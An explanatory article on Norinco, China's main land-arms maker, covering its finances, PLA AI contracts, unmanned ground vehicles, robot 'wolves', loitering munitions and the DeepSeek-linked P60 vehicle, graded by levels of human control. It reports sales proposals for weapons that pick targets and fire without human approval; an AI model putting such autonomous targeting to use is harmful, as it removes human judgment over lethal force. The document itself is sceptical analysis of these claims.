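# Norinco and AI-enabled unmanned ground weapons

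## What Norinco is and what it supplies to China's military AI programme

Norinco is the state-owned conglomerate that builds most of the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles and ammunition used by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Its full name is China North Industries Group Corporation (中国兵器工业集团, roughly "China ordnance industry group"). In recent years it has also offered unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), which are land vehicles or legged robots with no crew aboard, whether a person steers them by radio or software drives them. Norinco markets some of them as intelligent. It is harder to establish how much they can do without an operator, because most of the public evidence comes from arms exhibitions, state media, company brochures and procurement notices.

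Norinco grew out of a government ministry. In the planned economy, the Chinese state ran its arms factories directly through numbered machine-building ministries. From 1963 the Fifth Ministry of Machine Building was responsible for guns, tanks and ammunition, and in 1982 it became the Ministry of Ordnance Industry. The government abolished it in 1986 and by 1990 had gathered the factories under a single corporation, which still operated much like a ministry. On 1 July 1999, the State Council (China's cabinet) split each of the country's five large arms corporations in two, hoping the halves would compete. One half of the ordnance corporation became Norinco and took most of the heavy weapons. The other, China South Industries Group, took lighter weapons and a large civilian business that included Changan cars.

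The central government owns Norinco through the commission that supervises state assets, and the Communist Party picks its chairman. The group has many factories, research institutes and subsidiaries, and some of the subsidiaries are publicly traded. Inner Mongolia First Machinery, in Baotou, builds tanks and wheeled armoured vehicles, and a sister company in the same city makes artillery. The China North Vehicle Research Institute in Beijing designs vehicles. Other institutes work on guided missiles in Xi'an and on fire control, the sensors and computers that aim a gun, in Taiyuan. These institutes are closer to engineering bureaus than to university laboratories, and an armed unmanned ground vehicle needs several of them to supply its chassis, gun, sight and software.

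The group's trading arm, China North Industries Corporation (here called Norinco Corporation), is also known as Norinco. Founded in 1980, it sells the group's weapons abroad and has its own interests in oil, minerals and construction. People often confuse the two companies. Taipei Times (2025), for instance, printed the trading company's English name beside the group's Chinese name. The difference matters most when an export contract or a sanctions list names "Norinco", because the name could refer to either company.

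### Size, and the corruption investigations

Arms companies are usually compared using the Top 100 of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which ranks them each December by arms revenue, meaning income from military goods and services sold to military customers. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2024* (Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues, 2025) placed Norinco eleventh in the world. Its arms revenue fell 31 percent to about $14 billion in 2024, which implies about $20 billion in 2023. According to Taipei Times, this was the steepest fall among the Chinese firms. Norinco also has civilian sales, including chemicals, mining trucks and industrial explosives, and its total turnover is several times its arms revenue.

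A fall of that size is odd when China's defence budget keeps growing. Six of the eight Chinese firms in the ranking lost revenue in 2024, and their combined revenue dropped by 10 percent to $88.3 billion, the largest decline of any country on the list. Scarazzato and colleagues attribute the Chinese decline to allegations of corruption in procurement, which led the authorities to delay new purchases and review existing contracts.

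Norinco's chairman, Liu Shiquan, lost his seat in the national political advisory body, as did the chairman of China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), which makes rockets and missiles. The Wire China (2026) dates this to 2023, while a Polish newspaper report, Rzeczpospolita's *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* (2026), gives March 2024. According to The Wire China, both men later lost their company posts too. The leadership changes at both companies set off government reviews and delayed projects. Shanshan Mei, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told The Wire China that the investigations also make the whole bureaucracy more careful. Officials who fear that investigators will one day reopen a contract have little reason to sign it quickly. The anti-corruption campaign has also reached the agency that oversees the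 whole arms industry, whose former deputy head, Zhang Jianhua, was sentenced for bribery in August 2026.

Corruption probably doesn't fully explain the fall in Norinco's revenue. In a November 2026 analysis summarised by Rzeczpospolita, Lucie Béraud-Sudreau and Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, attribute part of the fall to a pricing reform. For years a major weapon usually went to one contractor, which recovered its costs plus a profit of 5 percent, so a more expensive weapon earned a bigger profit and nobody had a reason to save money. In 2019 the government and the military leadership brought in new rules, and the PLA began to use tenders and competitive negotiation more widely. One Norinco subsidiary, China North Communications Technology, attributed its own fall in revenue directly to the new pricing mechanism. If that is typical,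 some of Norinco's lost revenue reflects lower prices rather than fewer weapons, and the 31 percent fall in revenue doesn't mean that output fell by 31 percent.

The size of the decline is also uncertain. Béraud-Sudreau and Nouwens calculate that Norinco's defence revenue fell by 10 percent between 2021 and 2025, after inflation, while China's defence spending rose by 32 percent over five years. A loss of 31 percent in 2024 alone would fit the 10 percent figure only if Norinco had grown strongly beforehand or recovered most of the loss within a year. More likely, the two institutes start from different estimates. Analysts have to estimate what share of a Chinese conglomerate's sales is military, and their results can differ widely. For the aircraft maker AVIC, China's largest arms company, SIPRI's figure for 2024 is $20.3 billion, whereas the figure in the *Defense News* ranking for 2025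 is $32.2 billion.

Both institutes agree on the direction, and SIPRI's newest list suggests that the worst has passed. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Lopes da Silva, 2026) reports record combined revenue of $766 billion for the hundred firms, up 7.7 percent on the year before. The eight Chinese companies' revenue grew 3.2 percent, to $98 billion. SIPRI calculates growth on a constant set of firms in constant dollars, so comparing the totals in two editions does not give the same growth rates. According to VnExpress' *Doanh thu quốc phòng Trung Quốc hồi phục sau chiến dịch* (2026), purchases and deliveries are gradually returning to normal after the contract reviews, and the engine maker AECC was the only large Chinese arms firm whose revenue fell in 2025. Norinco's revenue therefore held steady or rose. Xiao Liang, a SIPRI researcher, told VnExpress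 that most of the big groups have finished replacing their managers and can now proceed with advanced weapons projects.

Arms revenue figures combine robots with shells and tanks, so they are a poor measure of a young product line such as UGVs. The PLA's requests to its suppliers help in assessing that product line.

### Intelligentized warfare and military-civil fusion

Chinese military writers divide modernization into three stages. The first is mechanization, which adds engines and armour, and the second is informatization, which adds networks, sensors and precision weapons. The third is intelligentization (智能化). The PLA uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI is central to sensing, decisions and weapons. It is pursuing all three stages at once, and Xi Jinping has urged it to speed up the third.

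This demand is hard for a maker of land weapons to meet. Tank factories are skilled at making armour, engines and guns, and they sell finished vehicles that may serve for thirty years. An intelligentized vehicle also needs cameras, laser scanners, onboard computers, radio links to other vehicles, and software that needs retraining and updates long after delivery. Such software is also hard to make work on the ground. A drone in open sky has few obstacles to avoid, but a UGV has to tell tall grass from a ditch and a soldier from a farmer. Norinco has some of this expertise, particularly in fire control, but much of the best Chinese work on vision, self-driving and language models has come from civilian companies and universities.

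Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is China's policy for drawing those firms and universities into military technology. An earlier policy worked largely in the other direction. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms factories to make civilian goods, partly to support the economy and partly to make the factories more efficient, and Norinco's mining trucks and chemicals belong to that tradition. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a pillar of defence policy. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) write that the PLA wants the policy both to bring civilian technology into weapons and to make outsiders compete for defence contracts that state-owned groups used to receive almost automatically. They add that Beijing now uses the phrase less often in public, though its goals appear unchanged.

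Under the first aim, Norinco can buy technology it lacks from private firms, as it does from Landship, a company that fits AI into military vehicles. But under the second, such firms can also compete with Norinco by selling directly to the PLA.

### Four levels of control

Words like "intelligent", "unmanned" and "autonomous" cover machines with very different degrees of human control. For example, both a remote-controlled gun carriage and a robot that picks its own targets are unmanned. It is more useful to sort these machines into four levels, based on whether a person or the machine drives, finds the target and decides to fire.

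1. A person steers and fires. A radio-controlled toy car works this way: let go of the stick and it stops.
2. The machine drives and a person fires. Some camera drones follow a cyclist along a road by themselves, but the cyclist chooses when to take the picture.
3. The machine finds targets and a person approves. A bank's fraud software does something similar when it spots a strange payment and asks the customer whether to block it.
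4. The machine selects and attacks without further approval. The everyday parallel is a spam filter that deletes messages unasked. Its owner switched it on and may have set some rules, but never sees the individual message before it goes.

A lethal autonomous weapon, which belongs on the fourth step, selects and attacks people or objects without further human action. States dispute the exact definition, and which weapons it covers depends largely on what counts as "selects" and "further".

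These steps are harder to tell apart in a real vehicle. A UGV that impresses in a demonstration by crossing rough country on its own at speed may be unable to recognise a target. The third step can also slide towards the fourth without any change to the machine. An operator who has two seconds for each of thirty targets, rather than a minute to study one, is mostly pressing a button, and whether a person "approves" in any serious sense then depends on training, workload and the quality of the video link. The level of control may also be a setting. If a robot can already find a target and show it to an operator for approval, letting it fire without approval could take only a fairly small software change, which nobody looking at the robot on a stand could see. An exhibition can therefore show that a vehicle exists and carries a gun, but it seldom shows which level of control the vehicle would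 use in combat.

### Norinco in the PLA's AI contracts

The PLA publishes some of its contract awards, which give a view of the programme that does not depend on marketing. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They found the notices through keyword searches, used large language models to sort them and extract the winner, price and competing bids, and checked a sample by hand. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, and sorted them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions, and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that report no state ownership.

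Norinco, CASC and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) are the three state-owned groups with the most contract awards. CETC, which makes radars and command systems, leads with 90 contracts from 155 bids. McFaul and colleagues credit Norinco with at least 26, a strong result for a company whose core business is armour and artillery. Norinco won these contracts while corruption reviews were reducing its revenue.

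McFaul and colleagues count an award notice as AI-related if the contract supports the development or use of AI-enabled or autonomous technology. This includes autonomous vehicles, virtual-reality platforms, logistics systems, testing equipment and smart manufacturing. For example, CASC's drone subsidiary won a contract for a ground-control simulator, and a CETC institute won work on big-data systems. Norinco's place near the top of the list therefore shows that it does a fair amount of AI business with the PLA, but not that the PLA is buying armed robots from it. Because award notices give little technical detail, McFaul and colleagues planned a companion study of bid solicitations, in which the PLA sets out what it wants to buy.

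About three quarters of the notices give a price, and those prices total $535.5 million over two years for all winners. State-owned firms received $242.9 million of this. Even if Norinco had won all of that share, it would be less than one percent of its arms revenue for the same two years. The average contract for state-owned firms was roughly $747,000, which will pay for a simulator, a software module or a development study, but not for a fleet of combat vehicles. If the PLA is buying armed UGVs in quantity, it is presumably paying for them through classified contracts or ordinary vehicle orders, neither of which would appear in this dataset.

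Secrecy is the study's most serious limit, as the study acknowledges. It uses only public notices, which are a small fraction of what the PLA published in the period, and it does not claim that the sample is representative. Notices from the first four months of 2023 are partly missing. Norinco's count is particularly affected by how the study treats subsidiaries. If a subsidiary names its parent on its website, the study credits its contracts to the parent. This is sensible, since a conglomerate's contracts would otherwise be spread across dozens of obscure institutes, but it means that Norinco's count combines the work of many separate organisations, while a start-up's count covers only its own. Norinco's total also omits contracts won by subsidiaries that do not name it as their parent.

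The findings on nontraditional vendors drew the most attention. These firms made up 243 of the 338 repeat winners and together won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two categories. Two thirds of them were founded after 2010. Their contracts were much smaller, averaging about $170,000, and only one firm, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, compared with 63 percent for state-owned firms. This seems to suggest open competition, but the notices list only the three most competitive bidders, so the comparison excludes firms that lost badly.

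How far this threatens Norinco depends on how one interprets the label. A company that reports no state ownership may still have informal or hidden ties to the state, and McFaul and colleagues think many do. The count of 764 awards also excludes organisations that won only once. The published averages imply that state-owned firms won about 410 awards, and research institutions won 423, so roughly 1,250 of the 2,857 awards must have gone to organisations that the study did not classify. If most of those are small private companies, which seems plausible, the outsiders' share is larger than the count of 764 suggests.

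Universities also win contracts, and two of them have trained engineers for the ordnance factories for decades. The Beijing Institute of Technology is among the fifteen organisations with the most awards. Nanjing University of Science and Technology, a centre for research on weapons and "intelligent" ammunition, won nine contracts, including one for a controller that helps to develop dexterous robot arms. Both belong to the Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of universities with close ties to the PLA.

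PLA demand for AI is growing. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about a fifth. The total value of the contracts rose by only 12.5 percent, so the average contract was smaller, and private vendors do best with small contracts. Norinco's advantage is in building vehicles and guns, which speech-recognition companies are unlikely to start making soon.

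## The unmanned vehicles, robots and munitions, and how much they do without an operator

Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, warned that a Chinese weapon's autonomy is hard to judge from its appearance. She found no direct evidence at the time that the PLA had formally fielded an "AI weapon". The PLA's dictionary had defined the term in 2011 as a weapon that "utilizes AI to pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically". She thought some systems came close, but technical details were scarce and some disclosures might be deliberate misdirection.

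Since then Norinco has shown many more machines, and its spokesmen have talked about them more freely, so most of them can be placed, at least provisionally, on the four levels of control. The evidence varies a lot in quality. Film of a person holding a controller is fairly strong evidence, but a specification sheet is only the seller's promise.

### Tracked and wheeled vehicles

Norinco brought ground robots to Airshow China, the arms exhibition in Zhuhai, in 2014. The defence news publisher Shephard Media reported a set of three machines: a six-wheeled carrier vehicle, a tracked robot called Sharp Claw 1 and a small quadrotor drone. Sharp Claw 1 was meant to let infantry scout and hit targets without exposing themselves much. This sounds like the first level, on which a person steers and fires, but a sales description is weak evidence.

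The evidence is much better for the Lynx, a six-wheeled all-terrain vehicle. In October 2021 Norinco posted a video of a family of unmanned versions, which also includes the later P60. Cranny-Evans described the video for the defence publisher Janes in *China displays family of unmanned Lynx high-mobility vehicles*. The operators wore PLA uniforms and had transmitters in backpacks and large handheld controllers with a screen for the vehicle's onboard systems. They seemed to work in pairs, with one driving and the other handling the weapon. One version carried a 40 mm gun and two missile launchers, and another fired a salvo from a 12-tube rocket launcher. A mortar version raised its barrel automatically but had no visible loading mechanism, so soldiers probably load it by hand.

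The armed Lynx therefore almost certainly belongs on the first level. It saves no manpower, since each vehicle occupies two soldiers, but it lets them stay farther from the enemy. Cranny-Evans attributes the Lynx family to both Norinco and its sister group, China South Industries.

Norinco showed two heavier machines at the 2024 airshow, the VT5U "unmanned light tank" and the VU-T10 "unmanned ground combat platform". Global Times' *Chinese tank maker stresses UAV threats with anti-drone modules, electronic warfare vehicles* (2024) lists both without explaining who drives or fires them. Remote control is the safest guess for the VT5U. The idea of an unmanned tank was not new, as Kania had already noted reports that the PLA was converting old tanks to run by remote control or with some autonomy.

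The VU-T10's operators sit at a remote control station on a separate command vehicle, according to Mandal in *China's Norinco conducts VU-T10 UGV trials*, which suggests that it belongs at the first level. Janes estimates that it weighs about 12 tonnes, and it carries a 30 mm gun, a machine gun and an anti-tank missile launcher. On 20 July 2025 Norinco posted film of it firing the 30 mm gun, but gave no results. The film does not show whether software helped to aim, or how the vehicle behaves when it has to find its own way. It also shows howitzers and rocket launchers hitting targets that drones had found, which requires a good radio link but no autonomy.

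Norinco claims more autonomy for the Sharp Claw VU-T2, the successor to Sharp Claw 1. It showed the 2.1-tonne tracked vehicle, armed with a 12.7 mm machine gun and a missile launcher, at the UMEX 2026 unmanned systems exhibition in Abu Dhabi. Army Recognition's *China Advances Sharp Claw VU-T2 Tracked UGV Toward Future Ground Combat* lists a laser scanner, cameras, radar, inertial navigation and digital maps. Software combines their data to steer the vehicle over long distances and to detect and identify targets ahead. "Intelligent" here would mean the second level plus the first half of the third, with the machine driving and pointing out targets and a person firing.

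Other figures in the same specification show why that claim matters, but also give reason to doubt it. Operators can control the VU-T2 from up to 1.5 kilometres away with a portable terminal, or about 3 kilometres with a larger station. At its average off-road speed of 20 km/h, the vehicle would cover 3 kilometres in nine minutes, and its electric range is over 100 kilometres. On a long trip, either the operators follow it or it drives itself. But the VU-T2 still has a crew of two, like the Lynx in the video. If it drove itself and picked out targets, one person might be enough, although an army could have other reasons to keep the second.

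Norinco showed its mine-clearing vehicle at the same exhibition as a 1:10 scale model. Army Recognition's *China Reveals New Tracked Unmanned Mine Clearing Vehicle at UMEX 2026* calls it a concept for "autonomous demining", but only presumes that it is "remotely operated or semi-autonomous", because the model has sensor housings and no crew compartment. The vehicle's level of autonomy can't be determined from a scale model like this.

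### Wolves, a humanoid soldier and a rifle

Airshow China opened again on 7 December 2026. Norinco displayed 468 items, 144 of them new or improved, according to *机器兵可同步复刻人体动作 人形机器兵首亮相* (2026), a state radio report carried by the Chinese news portal 中华网. In 2024 the company had shown 225 items, 68 of them new to the airshow. Its display doubled in size, but the share of new products stayed at about three in ten.

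Legged robots drew much of the attention. 管, 汤 and colleagues (2026), in *“狼”扛枪、“虎”扛炮！机器人家族整体亮相珠海航展*, reported for state television that Norinco was showing its whole robot family together for the first time. Besides the dog and the wolf, the family included a spider and a tiger, which carry heavier weapons. There is too little information on how soldiers control the spider and the tiger to judge how much they do without an operator.

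The wolf is a four-legged robot for ruins, alleys and stairs. In *中国机器狼又进化了！“狼窝”内部画面公开* (吴, 郭 and colleagues, 2026), Norinco expert Ben Chi said it has cameras at the front and laser scanners all round. Its weapon mount takes an automatic rifle, rockets or a small missile. In 2024, three wolves performed together as leader, shooter and helper. The 2026 wolves come in scouting, strike and one-way attack versions. An unmanned wheeled vehicle about the size of a shipping container, called the "wolf den", carries them.

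郑 (2026) reported in *聚焦航展丨机器狼升级！可以通过“狼窝”定向投送执行任务* that the den can drive itself to a dangerous area and release several wolves there, which puts it on the second level. The wolves are harder to place. In 郑's account, people in the rear direct the networked pack as it searches and attacks. *无人装备成为中国航展“明星展品”* (中国青年报 [China Youth Daily], 2026) instead paraphrases Ben Chi as describing wolves that connect to an intelligent command system for "unmanned intelligent control". The phrase could mean that software assigns the wolves their tasks while people decide on fire, or it could be a slogan. CGTN's *China's machine 'wolf pack' unveiled for urban combat* (2026) is more concrete, reporting that the wolves make maps, share information in real time and run at up to 15 km/h. These abilities are good grounds for placing the wolves on the second level, but none of them involves choosing whom to shoot.

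One new robot wolf is smaller and carries an explosive charge. 中华网's *中国航展上，人形机器兵首次亮相！* (2026) describes its role as suicide attack and "tracking strike". This could mean that a soldier marks the target and the robot only follows it, in which case a person has still made the choice, as with many guided missiles. It could also mean that the robot picks the target itself, which would put it on the third or fourth level.

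Norinco first showed its humanoid robot soldier in public at the same show. The robot is about the size of an adult and has prototype versions for engineers, scouts and chemical defence troops. An operator wears a motion-capture rig, and the robot copies the operator's movements to crouch, crawl or place a demolition charge. This is a very clear example of the first level. 中国青年报, however, calls the robot an "agent commander" (代理指挥员) and says it can lead several wolves and has some autonomy.

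Both descriptions could be true if the robot has two modes. But if the person in the rig is also directing the wolves, then that person is the commander and the robot relays the orders. In the demonstration, the humanoid crouched and waved to signal that the wolves could advance. The gesture was presumably for the audience, since the robot has an electronic link to the wolves. According to 中华网's *人形机器兵具备哪些过人之处 展现硬核协同作战能力* (2026), it exchanges information with them through a communications node that supports fibre-optic cable, 5G and paired radio.

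Norinco also showed a concept rifle, which isn't an unmanned weapon but has more explicit targeting software than most of the robots. In an interview recounted in 观察者网's *全新智能化枪械亮相航展，与无人装备互联协同* (2026), the company's spokesman explained that the rifle's "intelligence" consists of image recognition, which picks out a target, and a mechanism that corrects the direction of the barrel within a limited angle. The soldier can switch to a manual mode. The spokesman admitted that the rifle is less durable than an ordinary one, and predicted that training a marksman would take days or weeks instead of years. A soldier carries the rifle and decides when to use it, so it fits best at the third level, unless it can also fire by itself once it has aligned the barrel. The spokesman didn't say whether it can. He did say that the rifle might one day summon robot wolves and tigers.

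### Loitering munitions and drone launchers

A loitering munition is a flying weapon that circles an area until a target is found, then dives into the target. Because the search happens after launch, software can take over more of the decision about what to attack than it can with an ordinary missile, which a soldier usually fires with the target already in view.

The strongest claim of autonomy at the 2026 show concerns such a weapon. 法治网's *采用新能源动力、可联网智能作战，细看航展“无人军团”* (2026), a China News Service report on export vehicles, describes an unmanned tracked launcher with dozens of light loitering munitions. It can fire them in quick succession, like a rocket launcher, and they then cruise within a radius of ten-odd kilometres and "autonomously search for and attack" enemy targets. Taken literally, that is the fourth level. The phrase might omit an existing approval step, as marketing often does.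 But approving attacks for dozens of munitions in the air at once would take many operators or very quick ones, which makes the literal reading more plausible.

The report names no manufacturer for this launcher or for a small eight-wheeled vehicle that carries drones in three boxes, so it is unclear whether Norinco makes either. Wang Liyu, an observer quoted in the report, could only guess from the vehicle's five antennas how soldiers control it and its drones. Unmanned vehicles nearby carried Red Arrow anti-tank missiles, which Norinco makes, but another company could have fitted them to its own chassis. State media also showed two all-terrain vehicles that each hold 16 small one-way attack drones. 央视网's *“肚子里”藏16架无人机！珠海航展这台无人战车威力太强* (2026) describes them as remotely controlled, which suggests the first level, and also names no maker.

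The claims made for products that are certainly Norinco's are more modest. The company displayed its FL-300C loitering munition at an exhibition abroad in early 2026, according to an Asia Society newsletter on the PLA. At Zhuhai it introduced the BZK-005E1, a long-endurance drone that finds and strikes targets and can release loitering munitions to extend its reach. It could do this at any of the four levels. A planned version of the wolf den, the "beehive", would carry long-endurance drones and first-person-view drones. A pilot normally steers first-person-view drones through a nose camera, which puts them on the first level.

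### A dozen people and a hundred machines

The "unmanned autonomous platoon" is the most informative exhibit on human control. According to 中国青年报, a dozen or so people direct over a hundred air and ground machines from consoles in a vehicle, using vision-enhancing glasses. The newspaper doesn't name the maker, and Norinco is not the only candidate. *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026) describes a rival product for the same show, Hongshan, from the rocket maker CASC, which links drones, ground vehicles and boats under one AI control system.

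The newspaper gives only rough numbers, but exactly 12 people and 100 machines would mean about eight machines per person. The Lynx in the 2021 video needed two people per machine. Nobody can steer eight vehicles through rubble at once, so if the numbers are real and most of the machines move at the same time, software must be doing most of the driving. That would put the platoon at the second level or higher.

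How long a person could examine each proposed attack depends on how many of the machines look for targets and how often each one finds something. Nobody has published either figure. The table assumes that all 12 people spend all their time reviewing proposals and share the work evenly.

| Machines proposing attacks | Each proposes one every | Time to examine each proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 minutes | 72 seconds |
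| 100 | 1 minute | about 7 seconds |
| 20 | 1 minute | 36 seconds |

These figures overestimate the time available to judge each proposal. Some of the dozen will be commanding, repairing or navigating, and if they spend only half their time reviewing targets, every figure halves. Proposals also come in bursts. If 50 machines meet the enemy at once and each target stays visible for 30 seconds, each person has about four proposals to judge in that time, or 7 seconds for each. That is enough to recognise a tank in a clear picture, but hardly enough to tell whether a man behind a wall has a rifle or a shovel.

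So the ratio alone doesn't remove people from the decision. In a slow fight, the operators of a platoon of mainly scouts and cargo carriers would have over a minute per attack. In a fast fight, the same platoon would nominally be on the third level but close to the fourth in practice. Some people in the PLA regard human pace as the problem. *关注无人精确毁伤作战* (2026), an October article in the military's newspaper, 解放军报, argues that the traditional human-led way of striking targets, one domain and one step at a time, can hardly keep up with intelligentized war. One article isn't doctrine, but it helps explain why a company would advertise such a ratio.

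### Prototypes, export products and equipment in service

Much of this equipment is still some way from use in combat. The humanoid is a prototype, and the South Korean report *“포복하고 늑대로봇과 협업”...中, 휴머노이드 병사 공개* (박, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know whether combat units have it. The rifle is a concept, though the VU-T10 has fired its gun in a trial. Norinco presents much of the rest to foreign buyers, and the state radio report describes even the 2026 display in Zhuhai as arms-trade equipment. The PLA may buy a different version of an export product, or none at all.

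Evidence that the PLA uses these systems is less complete. Janes reported in 2026 that the PLA operates a Norinco vertical-takeoff drone, but the drone is for reconnaissance and is not a weapon. In August 2026 the PLA released footage of army troops training with robot dogs and small drones, but the caption in China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) doesn't name the manufacturer. The PLA uniforms in the Lynx video suggest the PLA may use that vehicle, but soldiers can take part in a company's demonstration without their unit owning the vehicle.

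A military parade is usually better evidence than a trade fair that the armed forces want a weapon, but it is not better evidence of what the weapon can do. When the GJ-12, an air force stealth drone, took part in the Beijing parade of September 2025, it was officially described only as an "unmanned wingman". The air force did not list its tasks until the 2026 airshow. They include suppressing air defences and supporting ground troops, but the list does not specify who approves the drone's attacks.

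Kania's caution has held up well. The evidence since 2020 is much better for remote control than for autonomy, because a controller is easier to film than a decision inside a computer. Film of a soldier with a controller proves that a person can run the machine, but it doesn't rule out another mode in which the machine runs without one. Claims about autonomous functions, from the VU-T2's target detection to munitions that search for targets on their own, still rest on statements by sellers and state media. A demonstration in which the operators switched off the radio link and the machine carried on would be more informative than any of the displays so far.

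## Where the AI comes from: the P60 vehicle, DeepSeek and US restrictions

The P60 is the best-known example of AI in a Norinco vehicle. Norinco unveiled it in February 2025, according to a Reuters investigation carried by TechCentral that October. Reuters reported that the vehicle was powered by DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 km/h. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that makes large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and lets anyone download them. Communist Party officials promoted the vehicle in press statements. Norinco and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions.

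Combat support usually means jobs such as carrying ammunition or fetching the wounded. So even taken at face value, the claim describes a P60 that drives itself, which is the second level of control, and doesn't concern weapons.

### A vehicle with two names

The name P60 and the DeepSeek claim both come from Chongqing Landship Information Technology rather than Norinco. According to Asia Times, Landship announced on 27 February 2025 that it had deployed DeepSeek in a self-driving military vehicle called the Xingji P60. Landship said it had displayed the vehicle at IDEX, an arms exhibition in Abu Dhabi, from 17 to 21 February. Online footage from the exhibition shows it on Norinco Corporation's stand, under the label CS/VP16B. The CS/VP16B is the Lynx. In the 2021 video that Cranny-Evans described, soldiers steered its unmanned versions by hand. Neither Reuters nor Asia Times quotes Norinco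 as saying that the vehicle ran DeepSeek.

Landship grew out of civilian self-driving research. Zhang Dezhao and other specialists from Tsinghua University founded it in 2012, and in 2015 they founded a sister company, IDriverPlus, to develop self-driving products. The two firms share a brand name, and IDriverPlus's chief technology officer is also Landship's general manager. In October 2024 IDriverPlus agreed to develop all-terrain unmanned rescue vehicles with a Norinco subsidiary in Harbin. Norinco was therefore working with these engineers before DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, on 20 January 2025.

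IDEX opened four weeks after that release. That was enough time for a competent team to download a model, run it on a computer in the vehicle and let visitors type questions to it, but hardly enough to test the model as part of a system that drives across rough terrain at 50 km/h.

Landship's own schedule is another reason to doubt that the vehicle shown in Abu Dhabi used DeepSeek. Landship's white paper on military uses of DeepSeek, *DeepSeek 军用场景智能化应用白皮书* (2025), was already in circulation on 11 February, before the exhibition. It ends with a research plan that lists getting R1 to run on Huawei's MDC, a computer for self-driving vehicles, as a goal for March. Under the plan, Landship commits only to demonstrations, and the paper mentions neither Norinco nor the P60. Landship may have finished early, used a different computer, or reached the model over a radio link. The vehicle may also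 have carried only Landship's driving software, with "DeepSeek" describing the next step. Observers could not tell which of these was true by looking at a parked vehicle.

The white paper is a sales document and was not written carefully. Its opening pages praise DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning for making decisions easier to explain, while a later page lists poor explainability as an obstacle to commanders' trust. It also says DeepSeek continually learns from new battlefield data, but a downloaded model's parameters stay fixed until somebody retrains it. In the paper, Landship also proposes uses well beyond driving, including ground vehicles that automatically choose a weapon and a method of attack, and weapons that divide their fire among several targets by threat and distance. These would belong on the fourth level, but none of the demonstrations in the research plan includes such a weapon.

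### Chassis, driving software, language model and computer

"DeepSeek-powered" treats several products from different suppliers as one. The table separates them.

| Part | What it does | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chassis | Carries the load and turns steering commands into movement | Norinco |
| Self-driving software | Detects obstacles, plans a path and steers | Landship, using civilian software |
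| Language model | Interprets orders and reports | DeepSeek |
| Onboard computer | Runs the software | Huawei in Landship's plan; unconfirmed for the vehicle at IDEX |

The chassis is the best documented of the four. Army Recognition's *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations* gives it a range of 200 kilometres, including 20 on electric power alone. It does not need AI, since the soldiers operated it with controllers.

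Driving needs software that reacts many times a second, and language models are poorly suited to that. Landship's target for Janus-Pro 7B, a smaller DeepSeek model that interprets images, was one result per second, so at 50 km/h the vehicle would travel about 14 metres between results. The target for R1 was five results per second, or nearly 3 metres between results. Ordinary self-driving software can detect a ditch and brake without generating text, and Landship had been selling such software for years.

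A language model is more useful one step earlier, when a soldier tells the vehicle what to do. Suppose a sergeant says, "Take these batteries to the squad behind the red barn, and stay off the road." The model could convert this into a destination, a load and a forbidden route. Mapping software would find the barn and calculate a path, and the driving software would follow it. The model could also condense a hundred sensor reports into three lines for a tired operator. Landship planned a demonstration of this sort for later in 2025, in which software would take an order in ordinary language, break it into tasks and help with decisions. Mistakes are still possible, for example if there are two red barns, but there is time to check with the sergeant.

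The plan also included off-road driving with a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text. One sensible design would let fast software steer while the slower model supplies information about the terrain, for example that a smooth green surface is a pond. DeepSeek would then help with driving, but the vehicle would still need other software to avoid hazards when that information arrived late.

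Size is another constraint. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they fill about 670 gigabytes of memory, far more than a vehicle computer normally has. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) cites authors at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy who consider R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. They recommend the "more compact" V3, but warn that it reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. However, DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and the full models are the same size, so the academy's authors must either mean some reduced version or be mistaken.

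If the P60 ran R1 on board, it almost certainly ran one of the small versions that DeepSeek released alongside the full model. DeepSeek made these by training other companies' open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on R1's answers. The language model in a "DeepSeek-powered" vehicle could therefore have been developed originally by a Chinese competitor or an American company.

### Trials and purchases since the exhibition

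No public evidence shows that the PLA has tested or bought the P60 as a DeepSeek vehicle. The evidence that it wants the same kind of software is stronger. McFaul, who led the study of contract awards, later wrote *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* with Bresnick. It describes a PLA request to suppliers for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. This is close to what Landship proposed, but the paper doesn't connect the request with Landship or Norinco, and a request doesn't prove that anyone delivered the system.

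Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek models and one that mentioned Qwen. Cheung and Lau found dozens of such documents over six months, and they say the procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. These numbers are too small to support Army Recognition's description of a PLA "standardizing" on DeepSeek. Much of the PLA's interest in DeepSeek is also in office work, such as translation and document drafting, which is cheaper to try than commanding vehicles and less dangerous to get wrong.

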